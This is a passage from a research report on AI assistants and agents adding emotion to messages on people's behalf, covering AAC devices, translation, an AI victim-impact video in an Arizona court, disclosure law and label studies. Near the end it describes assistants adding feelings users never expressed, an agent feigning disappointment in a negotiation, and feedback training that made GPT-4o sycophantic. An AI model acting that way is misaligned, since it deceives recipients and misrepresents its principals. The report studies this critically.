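In 2023, Stephanie Valencia and colleagues ran an early test of language models with 12 AAC users, who tried live suggestions for lengthening short replies, answering questions about their lives and asking for help. Participants thought the suggestions could save time and effort, but wanted the phrases to reflect their own style and preferences. *Why So Serious?* (2024) reports that they also feared relying on AI-generated replies would make them look unable to communicate or unwilling to make an effort. The penalty for known AI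 use is harsher on this group because they can't easily avoid it by writing the whole message themselves.

How much control users want depends on the moment. *Why So Serious?* is about witty remarks, which fail if they come late. The researchers interviewed seven AAC users, then built four AI interfaces for joking and tried them with five users, who accepted less control over the wording so they could make the joke in time. The samples are tiny, but the result makes sense, because a slightly off joke told at the right moment may represent a funny person better than a perfect one told too late.

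*I, Robot?* (2025) describes a much longer trial with a single participant, its lead author, who uses an AAC device. He recorded his device conversations for seven months, trained a model on them and then used its suggestions for three months. Personalised suggestions could make conversation faster and more fluent, but they could also weaken his sense of agency, exaggerate parts of his identity and bring up private matters in the wrong setting. The study concludes that users need control over what they say and how they say it.

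A model trained on an AAC user's past messages may also pick up habits that came from the device. Years of terse emails are fair evidence that an ordinary user likes to be terse, but an AAC user's messages may be terse only because typing was slow. A model that copied them would make the device's limits look like the user's personality. Users would need a way to tell the model which habits are their own.

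*Me, Myself, and My Voice* (2026), based on interviews with six device users, treats the device's voice as the user's public voice. It notes that AAC users and practitioners worry AI will make users sound alike and blur the line between their own words and the system's. People who can speak have other ways to show who they are when an assistant has flattened their emails, but a device user may depend on the same system for nearly every conversation, including those with family.

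#### Control over the tone

Deaf and hard-of-hearing people who use synthetic speech also can't check by ear how they sound. *Seeing the Voice, Preserving the Self* (2026) began with two remote focus groups on their experiences and emotional needs. The project aims to let users set the emotional tone of their speech themselves and give them a voice that reflects their own vocal characteristics. Its designers are looking for ways to show on screen the tone and emotion of the speech and whether they suit the occasion. This would help, but a label reading "regretful" only shows the user which tone the system was meant to produce, and a listener might still hear the speech as sulky.

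A device that detects users' feelings from their face or body could spare them the work of indicating emotion, but it may misread them. *A Cross Community Agenda for Speech AI* (2026) notes that models trained on outside observers' emotion labels do poorly at predicting what people say they feel. The problem could be worse for people whose condition affects their face. Some people with motor neurone disease laugh or cry involuntarily, without the matching feeling, so a device that relied on their expression could add sobs to a neutral remark.

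The paper proposes a set of tones that users recognise as their own and choose deliberately. A model trained on data they contribute and control would produce the tones, and sensors would be optional. To evaluate the system, users would report what they meant to convey, listeners would report what they heard, and researchers would assess any difference by standards the users had set. This test could catch errors that a rating of how natural the voice sounds would miss, such as a user choosing "mildly annoyed" and their sister hearing "furious".

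*It's Complicated* suggests a simpler approach, tone indicators that the user sets. Pressing "sorry" takes a moment, while typing a single word takes half a minute at the slowest speeds. The user has then chosen any regret the device adds to the sentence, so the rule allows it. This seems better than a flat default or a guess, but it doesn't fully solve the problem. Choosing a tone for every sentence is also work, and many users will presumably keep the default setting.

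### Speaking through translation

Human interpreters have long had to convey other people's feelings, and their professional codes are strict about how they do it. NAJIT, the American association for court interpreters, tells its members to preserve the register, style and tone of the original, keep hedges and false starts, and add or omit nothing. The standards of the National Council on Interpreting in Health Care likewise require interpreters to replicate the speaker's tone and correct their own mistakes. Under a model code for American courts, spoken-language interpreters should convey a speaker's emotional emphasis without acting out the emotion, so an interpreter for a sobbing witness should make the distress clear without sobbing. Sign-language interpreters do have to use facial expressions, because these are part of the language.

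The codes therefore prohibit omissions as strictly as additions. Interpreters also keep their own words separate from the speaker's. By convention, they say "I" for the speaker and call themselves "the interpreter" when they need to ask or explain something.

Even small departures from a speaker's words can change how listeners judge the speaker. For *The Bilingual Courtroom*, the linguist Susan Berk-Seligson played mock jurors two versions of the same Spanish testimony with an English interpretation. The interpreter used polite forms such as "sir" in one version and left them out of the other. Jurors who heard the polite version found the witness more convincing, competent, intelligent and trustworthy, so they were judging the witness partly on the interpreter's manners.

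#### Why a translation can't add nothing

Translating into some languages requires adding a signal that the original lacks. When an English speaker asks "Can you do Friday?", the German translation has to be either familiar or formal, because German has two words for "you". The translation tool DeepL lets users choose between formal and informal wording in some languages, but if they don't choose, the software selects one for them.

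Conventions for apologising also differ between cultures. In a survey by William Maddux and colleagues, Japanese students reported apologising more than twice as often in a week as American students. They were also more likely to regard an apology as a way to repair a relationship than as an admission of guilt. A bare "Can't make Thursday" may be brisk in English but rude in Japanese. An interpreter who adds a routine apology could therefore be preserving the speaker's tone, and the health care council asks interpreters in its code to convey "the content and spirit of the original message". This justifies a routine apology, but not an invented remark about how much the speaker had been looking forward to Thursday.

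In a serious apology, a single word can decide what the speaker has admitted. After an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter in April 2001 and the Chinese pilot died, the American ambassador wrote that the United States was "very sorry" for the loss. Chinese state media translated this with a phrase that means expressing deep apology, while American officials insisted that the letter expressed regret and wasn't an apology. China released the 24 crew members. The ambiguity probably suited both governments, and both had translators who understood it.

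An ordinary user of a translation app has no such help. One common check is to translate the result back, but in this example that could easily have returned "very sorry" again, leaving the user unaware of the error, because the English phrase covers both sympathy and guilt.

#### Carrying the tone of voice across

Traditional speech translation loses tone almost immediately. It works in three steps:

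1. Speech recognition turns the speaker's voice into text.
2. A translation model translates the text.
3. A synthetic voice reads out the translation.

Step 1 discards everything the voice conveyed beyond the words, so any emotion in step 3 has to be guessed from the text. Newer systems try to preserve the speaker's vocal expression in the translation. Meta's SeamlessExpressive, released in 2023, extracts a numerical summary of how the speaker sounds and uses it to guide the pace and pauses of the translated speech and to reproduce the speaker's vocal style and emotional tone. In 2025, Google added speech translation to Meet video calls and promised that it would keep the speaker's voice and tone.

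Copying the speaker's tone fits the rule much better than guessing does, because the emotion comes from the speaker. But listeners from other countries may not hear the same emotion that the speaker's compatriots would. Klaus Scherer, Rainer Banse and Harald Wallbott (2001) had people in nine countries listen to German actors speaking meaningless sentences in angry, sad, fearful, joyful and neutral voices. Listeners identified the emotion correctly 66% of the time, far more often than they would have by guessing. Accuracy was highest in Germany, at 74%, and lowest in Indonesia, at 52%, and it generally fell as the listeners' language became less like German. So even if a system copied the tone perfectly, some listeners would still hear the wrong emotion. A system that adjusted the tone for the new audience might do better, but it would again be deciding how the speaker should sound.

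These were also actors making each emotion as clear as they could. Everyday regret about a cancelled lunch is subtler and presumably gets lost more easily.

Translated text also loses feeling, or at least it used to. Mohammad Salameh, Saif Mohammad and Svetlana Kiritchenko (2015) found that people were significantly worse at recognising the sentiment of Arabic social media posts after translation into English. Translation software has become much better since then. When Chen and Chen translated messages into German and back, the messages kept most of each social signal. But German is close to English, and translating a message back into its original language can't show how a German reader would have taken it.

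#### Translated apologies

Glikson and Asscher (2023) set their experiments in a multilingual workplace, where somebody might reasonably need help with the language. Their participants penalised a translated apology less than one AI had written.

The smaller penalty for AI translation is fair only if the translation doesn't change the regret the sender expressed. A general-purpose language model can polish a message while translating it, and a user who can't read the result won't know whether it did. If "I regret the delay" arrives as "I am terribly ashamed of this delay", the recipient will judge the AI's involvement less harshly, thinking it only translated, and will believe the sender expressed the shame.

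### Speaking for the dead

In an AI video played in a Phoenix courtroom on 1 May 2025, Christopher Pelkey appeared to forgive the man who had killed him. Pelkey, a 37-year-old army veteran, died in 2021 when Gabriel Horcasitas shot him during a road rage confrontation at a red light. A jury convicted Horcasitas of manslaughter, leaving Judge Todd Lang to decide the sentence. Arizona lets victims' families address the court before sentencing. Martinson (2025), in *AI Video Pushes Boundaries Of Victim Impact Statements*, counted nearly 50 written statements and 10 spoken ones.

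Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, had struggled to write hers. She told NPR that she kept hearing "his voice in my head" (Michigan Public, 2025). She wrote a script for him, and her husband made a video of an AI likeness of Pelkey speaking it. The likeness introduced itself as an AI recreation, told Horcasitas that in another life they probably could have been friends, and said, "I believe in forgiveness and in God who forgives."

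Gault (2026), in *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge*, reports that Wales wrote everything the likeness said, so no AI system chose that sentiment or those words. The software supplied the face and voice, which gave the impression that Pelkey himself was forgiving the man in front of him.

The evidence that Pelkey would have expressed forgiveness was indirect. His sister, Wales, was close to him and believed he would have, and the state later argued that the video was consistent with something he had written, which his brother read out in court. The family had asked for the maximum sentence, so the forgiveness in the video wasn't simply their own feeling.

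The judge said, "I loved that AI," and called the forgiveness genuine. According to PetaPixel's *Slain Man’s AI-Generated Avatar Delivered a First-of-its-Kind Victim Statement in Court* (2025), he also told the family that "you allowed Chris to speak from his heart as you saw it". The words "as you saw it" suggest that he remembered who had written the script. But he went on, "I didn't hear him asking for the maximum sentence", as if the avatar's words were Pelkey's own. He then sentenced Horcasitas to ten and a half years. The prosecution had asked for nine and the defence for seven.

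#### The appeal

On 30 September 2026, the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but threw out the sentence. Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026) quotes the opinion. The court objected that the video showed Pelkey's thoughts as his sister imagined them, and that it "erases the interpretive distance" between what a family believes the victim would have said and the victim's own voice. The likeness had also called the video "a true representation" of who Pelkey was. "No disclaimer could cure that error," the court wrote. It did not object to the real footage of Pelkey in the video.

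Horcasitas hadn't objected to the video at sentencing, so he had to meet a demanding standard called fundamental error. The court couldn't tell exactly how the video had affected the sentence but had no doubt that it had, and found the hearing fundamentally unfair.

An added feeling can have effects that its content wouldn't suggest. A message of forgiveness could harm the person forgiven, possibly because a generous, likeable victim makes the killing seem worse. Wales told KYMA (2026), in *Arizona Court of Appeals orders resentencing in road-rage case*, that her goal had been "to humanize Chris", and told Gault that she meant to sway the judge. The judge's remarks don't show that this effect led him to go beyond the prosecution's request, and he might have given ten and a half years without the video.

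#### Was it his statement?

Several arguments favour treating the video as Pelkey's statement, or at least as a legitimate way to convey his views:

- Relatives have always told courts what the dead would have wanted, and nobody alive was better placed than his family to know.
- The video was open about its origin. On appeal, the state and the family argued that it was clearly credited to his sister and no different from other videos shown at sentencings, as Mealey's (2026), in *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal*, reported.
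- Its audience was a judge and not a jury. For this reason among others, Maura Grossman, a professor who studies AI in legal cases, saw no major legal or ethical problem at the time, according to WBHM's *After an Arizona man was shot, an AI video of him*.

The third argument looks weak in hindsight, since a trained judge heard the introduction and still spoke of Pelkey's "obvious forgiveness". The second has a similar problem, because although the judge knew the video was artificial, its form encouraged him to respond as if Pelkey were present. Horcasitas's lawyers argued that the lifelike recreation gave the words "an authority and authenticity" that affected the judge psychologically.

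The first argument is the strongest, but it supports only a claim about Pelkey's character. Being a forgiving man is different from having forgiven a particular person, which often takes a struggle, and some forgiving people find one thing they can't forgive. Pelkey never had the chance to consider his family's grief or Horcasitas's conviction. Even if Wales was right about what her brother would have decided, the video presented a decision he never made.

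An interpreter's code would have prohibited it for a related reason. Wales used "I" for her brother, as an interpreter would, but there was no original statement for her to interpret. She could have conveyed the same belief by saying "My brother would have forgiven you," which would have left the judge free to ask how she knew.

People can authorise some statements before they die, though Pelkey did not. Somebody with a terminal illness could write a farewell and ask for a copy of their voice to read it at the funeral. The feeling and the words would be theirs, and the software would add only the delivery.

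### Who can correct the mistake and who pays for it

Principals in all three groups find it difficult or impossible to do the usual check, which is to read the message and change it. What could replace that check depends on the group.

| | Device user | Person speaking through translation | Dead person |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Best evidence of the feeling** | The user's own answer, if there is time to give it | What the speaker said and how they said it | Writings, and the memories of relatives |
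| **Who can catch a mistake** | The user, though a deaf user may need a visual display | Usually someone who knows both languages | Nobody with direct knowledge |
| **Who pays for it** | Mostly the user | The speaker and the recipient | The living, and the dead person's reputation |

A device user who sets the tone to "delighted" mainly risks their own relationships, and can say afterwards that the tone came out wrong. That is a good reason to let device users add as much expression as they like, but not to choose it for them. The rule against adding emotions the user never expressed works for this group if a single key press counts as expressing a feeling.

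A translation can be checked against the original, but the two people who depend on it often can't do this themselves. If a patient's fear is translated as mild concern, the doctor may pay less attention, and neither of them will know why. Here the interpreters' rule, which forbids omissions as firmly as additions, is better than one that forbids only additions. When the target language forces a choice, such as between sympathy and guilt, the software could ask the speaker which they mean before translating. Frequent questions would be too disruptive in a live conversation, so it would have to ask only about words with serious consequences.

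When someone has died, no better evidence of what they felt will ever arrive, and the person who risks most may be someone like Horcasitas, who had no part in making the statement. The ruling also burdens Pelkey's family, who now face another sentencing after five years of court hearings. Gault reports that the same judge will preside and that Wales is prepared to read the script aloud herself. "Chris's sentiment does not change," she said. "The delivery method will." The judge would then hear the same words about forgiveness from the person who wrote them.

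## What disclosure would have to say, and to whom

Disclosure is the usual remedy for AI content that might mislead people. When the AI adds emotion, the value of disclosure depends on which facts are disclosed and to whom. The judge treated the forgiveness in the Pelkey video as Pelkey's own, even though the video was introduced as an AI recreation.

### Four things to disclose

An assistant could reveal four facts about the Thursday message. The table shows how far each one would address the two charges if the recipient learned it.

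| Fact | Possible wording | Deceiving the recipient | Misrepresenting the principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI was involved | "Written with AI" | Helps only if the recipient guesses what the AI changed | Hardly helps, since the recipient may still credit the user with the feeling |
| The AI changed the emotional tone | "AI made this message warmer" | Helps partly, because the recipient knows to discount the warmth but not by how much | Helps partly |
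| The AI added particular signals | "AI added 'I was really looking forward to Thursday'" | Answers the charge for those words | Mostly answers it, though the words still go out in the user's name |
| The principal approved the message | "The sender read and approved this" | Doesn't help, and may make things worse | Answers it, if the user read the draft properly |

"Written with AI" leaves the recipient to guess whether the AI corrected punctuation or added regret the sender never expressed. When Chen and Chen gave an AI reader a similar note, the reader's judgments barely improved. If the user had been dreading Thursday but approved the message anyway, a note disclosing that approval would make the recipient more confident in a false claim about the user's feelings.

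Naming the added words would correct the recipient's beliefs most precisely, but few senders would accept it. A friend who reads that AI added "I was really looking forward to Thursday" may conclude that the user didn't want to come, when the user may have been looking forward to it and just typed in a hurry. A precise disclosure can therefore replace one false belief with another. It is even less suitable when the assistant has removed something, because a user who asks for help sounding calm doesn't want the recipient to learn that AI took out "I'm furious".

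Disclosure is much more useful to the principal than to the recipient, because a principal who sees an added sentence before the message is sent knows whether it is true and can delete it. If an honest principal checks every addition, any feeling left in the message is one they have and want to express, so the recipient needs no warning about it. The recipient might still want to know who chose the words, but that would tell them more about the principal's effort than the principal's feelings.

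Telling the principal isn't enough when the principal is happy to mislead, like the guitar buyer who wanted a lower price by any means. A marked-up draft would only show that buyer how well the assistant was doing. Telling the recipient doesn't help a user who never sees what the assistant sent on their behalf.

### Who people think should know

Guerouaou, Vaiva and Aucouturier (2021), in *The shallow of your smile*, asked 303 people whether it was acceptable to keep an altered voice secret. The participants lived in France, were mostly university students and had an average age of 26. They read about MyVoicePlus, an imaginary device that changes the emotion in a voice during a conversation, and judged 12 possible uses. These included:

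- a patient with depression who wants to sound more enthusiastic to people close to them;
- a politician who uses the same effect to attract supporters;
- a waiter who hopes for bigger tips;
- a new actor with stage fright;
- call-centre workers who hear angry customers' voices softened;
- a patient with post-traumatic stress disorder who retells the trauma while hearing their own voice made less anxious.

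Participants rated each use from 1 (totally unacceptable) to 9 (totally acceptable). Uses that everyone involved knew about averaged 6.49. Medical uses scored slightly higher than uses meant to give somebody an advantage (6.7 vs. 6.2), and reducing anxiety scored higher than enhancing a smile (6.8 vs. 6.3).

The average was still 6.08 when the user hid the device from the people around them, but it fell to 3.3 when a doctor or coach hid the alteration from the user. About half of the participants imagined using the device themselves and the rest imagined somebody else using it. This made no significant difference, so they weren't simply allowing themselves something they would deny to others.

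In this report's terms, participants tolerated withholding disclosure from recipients but not from principals. If people generally feel this way, most would be satisfied with an assistant that shows its user every added "so sorry" and tells the recipient nothing.

I don't think the 6.08 can support so strong a conclusion. Participants read in the question that secrecy would make the device considerably more effective, so they were weighing a lie against a stated benefit. And only four of the 12 uses changed the voice that other people heard. In another four, the device changed the voices that reached the user, and in the remaining four, users heard their own altered voice. The average for secrecy combines all 12 uses, even though a participant could think that a trauma patient needn't tell friends about a therapy exercise without approving of a fake smile.

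The user wears MyVoicePlus in the ear and on the throat, so the 3.3 may also partly reflect an objection to someone fitting a device without proper consent, as Guerouaou and colleagues suggest. People might be less bothered by a setting in a video-call app.

The sample was young, well educated and French, and participants more familiar with science fiction were more accepting. Participants had to imagine a filter that worked perfectly and that nobody would recognise as fake. One of the study's authors advises Alta Voce, which develops voice transformation, and this is declared in the paper.

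Most of the uses were also fairly benign. Guerouaou and colleagues describe a more worrying one from an earlier experiment, in which mock patients phoned an emergency medical line. Doctors responded more urgently when software had made the caller's voice more dominant, but they attributed their decisions to the medical situation, not the voice. In a real emergency service, altering a caller's voice this way could delay help for someone sicker, so a listener in that position has a strong claim to know about it.

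Purcell, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Fears about AI-mediated communication are grounded in different expectations*, found that people rated the use of AI tools in communication as less acceptable when it was secret. They showed 477 people in Britain examples of tools that alter text, voices and video. On an acceptability scale from 1 to 5, open use averaged 3.41, above the midpoint, and secret use averaged 2.72, below it.

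Each of those participants had rated open and secret use side by side. In a second study, 765 Americans saw only one or the other and rated it from 0 to 100. Open use got 56.9 and secret use 53.6, a difference just short of statistical significance. People seem to care about disclosure when somebody raises it, but they may not miss it otherwise. A company that asks its customers whether they want disclosure could get either answer, depending on how it asks.

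Participants in both studies expected other people to use the tools much more than they would themselves. In the American study, the averages were 71 for others and 40 for themselves. Participants expected more use of tools they found more acceptable, but this link was over twice as strong for their own use as for other people's (slopes of 0.78 and 0.34). Purcell and colleagues conclude that people expect others to use AI irresponsibly. That reading is a little harsh, because participants may just have thought that other people have different standards, or that strangers are hard to predict. Either way, people who believe that everyone else is quietly using AI have less reason to disclose their own use.

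### What a label costs the sender

Disclosing AI help also hurts how the sender is seen, at least for warm messages. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* reports two experiments with a fictional friend called John, who has worked with the participant on a neighbourhood event. In the larger one, 280 people read a message in which John thanked them, apologised, boasted or blamed them. Half saw the label "parts of this message were written with the help of AI" on the message. All participants then rated John's warmth from 1 to 7.

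| John's message | Without a label | With the AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 |
| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 |
| Boast | 4.08 | 4.31 |
| Blame | 4.08 | 4.22 |

The label lowered John's rating by about a point when he apologised and by slightly less when he said thank you. His ratings rose slightly when he boasted or blamed, but those increases could be due to chance. A general dislike of AI would have lowered all four ratings, so the researchers conclude that the label weakens whatever evidence a message gives about its sender.

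The smaller experiment, with 119 people, measured that evidence directly. Participants rated how likely a warm person and a cold person would each be to write as John did, and the researchers combined the two ratings:

evidence of warmth = rating for a warm person ÷ (rating for a warm person + rating for a cold person)

A score of 0.5 means the message doesn't help tell warm people from cold ones. John's apology scored 0.75 without the label and 0.50 with it, so the label removed all of the apology's value as evidence. The blaming message moved from 0.39 to 0.50, but that change wasn't statistically significant. The evidence that labels soften harsh messages is therefore weaker than the evidence that they undermine kind ones.

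The researchers also asked participants who saw the label why they thought John had used AI. About half of the reasons were that he needed help finding the words, and only 9 of 145 reflected badly on his feelings towards them. One participant wrote that John wanted to say thanks but didn't have time to write a thoughtful message. Readers of a general label apparently tend to assume that the feeling was the sender's and the wording was the AI's. In the Thursday message, however, the feeling came from the AI. The label would lower the recipient's opinion of the user without correcting the belief that the user was sorry.

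The experiments had Americans read made-up messages from an imaginary friend, and didn't measure whether anyone would treat John differently afterwards. Other work is consistent with their findings, though. In the 2023 experiment by Bingjie Liu, Kang and Wei, AI help made a friend's reply less satisfying, and participants reacted about as badly when the friend had got help from another person. That suggests they objected more to outsourced effort than to machines.

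Disclosing AI help can also make managers seem less sincere. Peter Cardon and Anthony Coman (2025) surveyed about 1,100 professionals about congratulatory emails written with different amounts of AI help. About 83% considered a supervisor sincere if AI had helped only a little, compared with 40–52% if it had done most of the writing. Participants were more lenient about their own use of AI than about a supervisor's, so a manager who judged the likely reaction by their own feelings would underestimate how insincere they would seem.

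### Why senders keep quiet

A sender who keeps quiet pays only if somebody finds out. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann (2025) reported 13 experiments in which people who disclosed using AI lost trust. Being exposed by someone else was worse still, so silence is a gamble. John's apology shows how the gamble might look. The label costs him 5.83 − 4.75 = 1.08 points for certain. Suppose, as an invented figure, that exposure would cost twice as much, or 2.16 points. Silence is then cheaper on average whenever the chance of exposure is below

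1.08 ÷ 2.16 = 50%

Since most recipients of personal messages don't suspect AI, the real chance is probably well below that for an ordinary apology.

If labels are voluntary, senders also have some reason to label their harsh messages but none to label their warm ones. A label may slightly soften an angry complaint, and earlier research cited with the John experiments found that people held senders less responsible for a conversation that went badly if AI had been involved. Recipients would therefore see labels mostly on harsh messages, where added warmth isn't the problem.

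People who write their own apologies would benefit if everyone else labelled theirs, because an unlabelled apology would become believable again. But whoever adds a label helps other people and is left worse off, which is the usual argument for making a disclosure compulsory.

### What European law requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, is the most developed attempt at compulsory disclosure. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, gave companies until 2 December 2026 to start marking the output of generative systems that were already on the market, so all of the article's duties are now in force. A company that breaches them can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

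Three of the duties matter here:

- **AI that deals with people directly.** Companies must design such systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI.
- **Generated or altered content.** Companies must make their systems mark text, audio, images and video in a form that software can detect. They don't have to do so for standard editing, or where the system doesn't substantially alter the user's input or its meaning.
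- **Deepfakes.** Anyone who uses AI professionally to produce a deepfake must disclose this in a way people can see or hear. A similar rule covers text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how to apply these rules. They aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

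If the user properly reviews the assistant's Thursday message and sends it, the recipient has no right to a visible label. The guidelines don't count this as dealing directly with an AI, and the rule on published text doesn't apply to private correspondence, even at work. The Act also excludes people who use AI for purely personal purposes, although the company that made the assistant still has to mark its output.

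The law requires more of an agent that sends the message by itself. According to the Commission, agents must disclose that they are artificial and whom they are acting for. This applies to agents that manage correspondence, make bookings or negotiate. The duty falls on the company that built the agent, so it holds even when the user's purpose is private. An AI label at the top of an email would be enough, but a vague reference to an "assistant" or a mark that only software can read would not.

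Under the guidelines, agents should also identify themselves to the people instructing them at key steps, such as authorisation and reporting. This comes close to telling the principal, but it covers the agent's identity, not what the agent has said. An agent could write "I am an AI system acting for Maya, who is heartbroken about Thursday" and still comply, even if Maya had expressed no such feeling.

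#### Does a warmer tone change the meaning?

Whether software has to mark a message it has made warmer depends on whether adding warmth counts as standard editing. A company could argue that it does, because in the Thursday message the user still says they can't come that day and suggests Friday, however politely the assistant words it.

The Commission's guidelines make that argument difficult. Under them, editing stops being standard when it materially changes a text in ways that affect its "meaning, style or intent". They exempt spelling, grammar and minor stylistic polishing, but not rewriting that changes style, structure and meaning. A sentence about looking forward to Thursday adds a claim that wasn't in the draft, so it changes the meaning on almost any reading. "Kind regards" presumably counts as minor polishing. "So sorry" is harder to classify because it may be only a courtesy,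 but replacing a neutral tone with a contrite one changes the style and perhaps the apparent intent. The guidelines call for a case-by-case assessment, which will be hard to automate for a tool that edits millions of messages.

Two of the exemptions are hard to reconcile with the mistakes described in the previous section. The Commission exempts AI translation of text, though a translation can turn "I regret the delay" into an expression of shame. It also exempts communication devices for people with disabilities, on the ground that they don't alter the meaning of what the person says. That is reasonable for a device that reads typed words aloud, but less so for one that suggests the words. The guidelines do limit the exemption to systems that "only" transform authentic human input.

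Much of this makes little practical difference to the recipient, who can't see the mark. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) describes how Anthropic will add an invisible watermark to text from future Claude models. The watermark indicates only how likely it is that Claude was involved, and doesn't identify a person or a conversation. It works by slightly influencing the model's choice of words. A co-chair of the group that drafted the EU's code of practice said that this harms quality only in very short texts, with a threshold of 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. The Thursday message is well below that threshold, at fewer than 20 words.

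The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced the voluntary code in June. Companies that sign it agree to mark content in several layers, including digitally signed metadata, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). Even if these marks worked perfectly, they would show only that an AI was involved, which is the least useful of the four disclosures.

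#### When an altered face or voice is a deepfake

The Act defines a deepfake as AI-generated or altered image, audio or video that resembles existing people, objects or events and would falsely appear authentic. The definition applies whether or not anyone meant to deceive. One of the Commission's examples is a realistic avatar of a chief executive congratulating employees on their work, which the company must label. The employees will then know that the chief executive didn't record the video, but not whether the chief executive was pleased with them or even saw the script.

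A filter that only brightens a real smile is harder to classify. The Commission says that cosmetic adjustments may be too minor to create a deepfake. It also says that technical changes to a radio broadcast don't create one if they leave the speakers' words and "way of speaking" alone, which implies that changing how someone speaks might. In the dating experiment described earlier, a small change to a smile altered what people believed about their partner's interest, which seems a good reason to treat such filters as more than cosmetic. A dating company that secretly brightened its customers' smiles might well have to disclose it because it would be acting professionally, while a customer who brightened their own smile for a date would not be, and so would not have to disclose it.

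### American rules on bots and calls

The United States has no federal law like Article 50. State laws on bots mostly deal with commerce and elections. California's, in force since 2019, bans misleading people online about a bot's artificial identity in order to deceive them and influence a sale or a vote. An agent that posed as a human buyer and feigned disappointment over a guitar might break it. But the law protects anyone who discloses the bot, so an agent that said it was a bot could still feign disappointment without breaking this law. Utah requires businesses to disclose their use of generative AI if a consumer clearly asks. A 2025 Maine law requires businesses to tell consumers when they are dealing with a chatbot that could be mistaken for a person.

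The rules for phone calls are stricter. In February 2024, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. Calling a mobile phone with such a voice generally requires the recipient's consent, and the message must begin by identifying who is responsible for the call. An agent that phones a friend to cancel dinner would have to say whom it is calling for, much as in Europe. The friend probably consented by giving the user their number, though few people expect calls from software when they give out their number.

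Later in 2024, the commission proposed that callers also be required to disclose that a voice is AI-generated. In June 2025, the Supreme Court decided that federal trial courts needn't follow the commission's interpretations of the telephone law, so those courts could reject the 2024 ruling.

None of these American rules covers a person who sends a friend an AI-written apology under their own name, and none addresses whether an expressed feeling is real.

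### Three designs

#### A general label

A label such as "Written with AI" is easy to add and treats all senders alike, and officials can check whether it is there. But it does not tell readers that the AI added an emotion, and they tend to assume that the sender felt it. If most messages carried the label, people would stop noticing it. The Commission warns of this effect, which designers call "banner blindness".

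The paper on the John experiments suggests showing the sender's effort instead, for example by indicating that they spent a long time on a message or struggled to find the words. This would help people who work hard on an apology with AI and currently get no credit for it. But effort is only indirect evidence of feeling, because people also work hard on apologies they don't mean. Software could also fake the evidence by leaving a draft open for twenty minutes.

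#### A marked-up draft

A writing assistant could show its user each emotional signal it adds, the way word processors show tracked changes. The user in the Thursday example would see their own four words in black and "I'm so sorry, I was really looking forward to Thursday" in another colour. This would give the third disclosure to the user, who is the person able to act on it.

In the earlier example of 100 drafts with added feeling, a user who skimmed caught only 4 of the 40 bad additions, and about 63% of the messages sent were right. If highlighting raised the number caught to 30, the user would send 70 drafts, and 60 of them (86%) would be right.

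Leaving the additions out unless the user taps to include them might do better still. A hurried user might accept 20 of the 60 good additions and 2 of the 40 bad ones, so the user would mean 20 of the 22 feelings expressed (91%). The other 78 messages would go out plain, including 40 in which the user would have liked to express the feeling. Omitting a feeling the user has seems better than sending one they don't have, because they can still say "I was sorry to miss you" in person, whereas taking back an expression of regret is awkward.

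The figures are invented, and an experiment would have to establish how much people notice. Highlighting also works less well for speech, where there may be nothing to mark except the tone of the whole sentence. The assistant could play the message to the user before sending it, but people who use an assistant to save time may not listen.

#### An agent that says whose feeling it reports

No user reads an unsupervised agent's draft, so the agent has to be clear with the recipient. Like a human interpreter, it could keep its own words separate from the user's. Suppose the agent works for a user called Maya. It could choose its wording according to what it knows:

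- If Maya asked it to apologise: "Maya says she's very sorry."
- If Maya mentioned no feeling: "Maya can't make Thursday. Would Friday suit you?"
- If it is guessing: "I expect Maya will be sorry to miss you, though she hasn't said so."

The last version is honest but odd, and if the agent guesses correctly, it could reveal something Maya meant to keep to herself. The second version is better for most messages. The agent can still be polite on its own behalf, for instance by thanking the recipient for being flexible, without attributing gratitude to Maya.

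This design answers both charges and requires little more of an agent than European law already does, since the agent has to name Maya anyway. Its main drawback is that some friends will feel brushed off. A recipient who gets "Maya can't make Thursday" from a machine may think less of Maya than one who gets a warm note that seems to come from her. Companies that compete to make their users look good will be tempted to add the warm note.

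An agent also has an advantage over any label because it can answer the recipient's questions. If the friend writes back "Is she upset about it?", the agent can answer "She didn't say, but I can ask her." The European guidelines require agents to be honest when people ask whether they are AI, but include no similar rule for questions about the user's feelings. To answer such questions truthfully, the agent would need to keep a record of what Maya expressed, separate from what it added.

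## How instructions and training could govern added emotion

An agent will keep Maya's feelings separate from its own additions only if its developer has trained or instructed it to. Ordinary training may well teach it to mix the two, and the rules developers publish for their models were written mainly with users in mind, not the people who receive their messages.

### Why assistants add warmth nobody asked for

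A language model first learns to predict what people write. People who cancel a meeting usually apologise, so a typical cancellation contains an apology whether or not the user's draft did. Developers then adjust the model with ratings, often like this:

1. The model writes two answers to the same request.
2. A person picks the better one, or a second model trained to imitate such choices does.
3. Training makes answers like the winner more likely.

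Suppose the request is to send "Can't make Thursday. Friday?" and one of the two drafts adds "I was really looking forward to Thursday!" A rater may well find that draft nicer, and won't be misled if the added sentence is false, because the message is for someone else. The rater also doesn't know how the user felt, so even a conscientious rater who had been told to mark down false statements would have no basis for marking down this one.

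Users know more about their own feelings than raters do, so their feedback ought to help. But a user can like a draft because it makes them look good. The guitar buyer would have given the feigned disappointment a thumbs-up, and the seller had no way to give feedback.

The clearest evidence that feedback can push a model this way comes from April 2025, when an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) quotes OpenAI's explanation, in which the company partly blamed an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's written rules already discouraged flattery, so the training had overridden them. Similarly, in 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic found that agreeing with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred in the human preference data they analysed.

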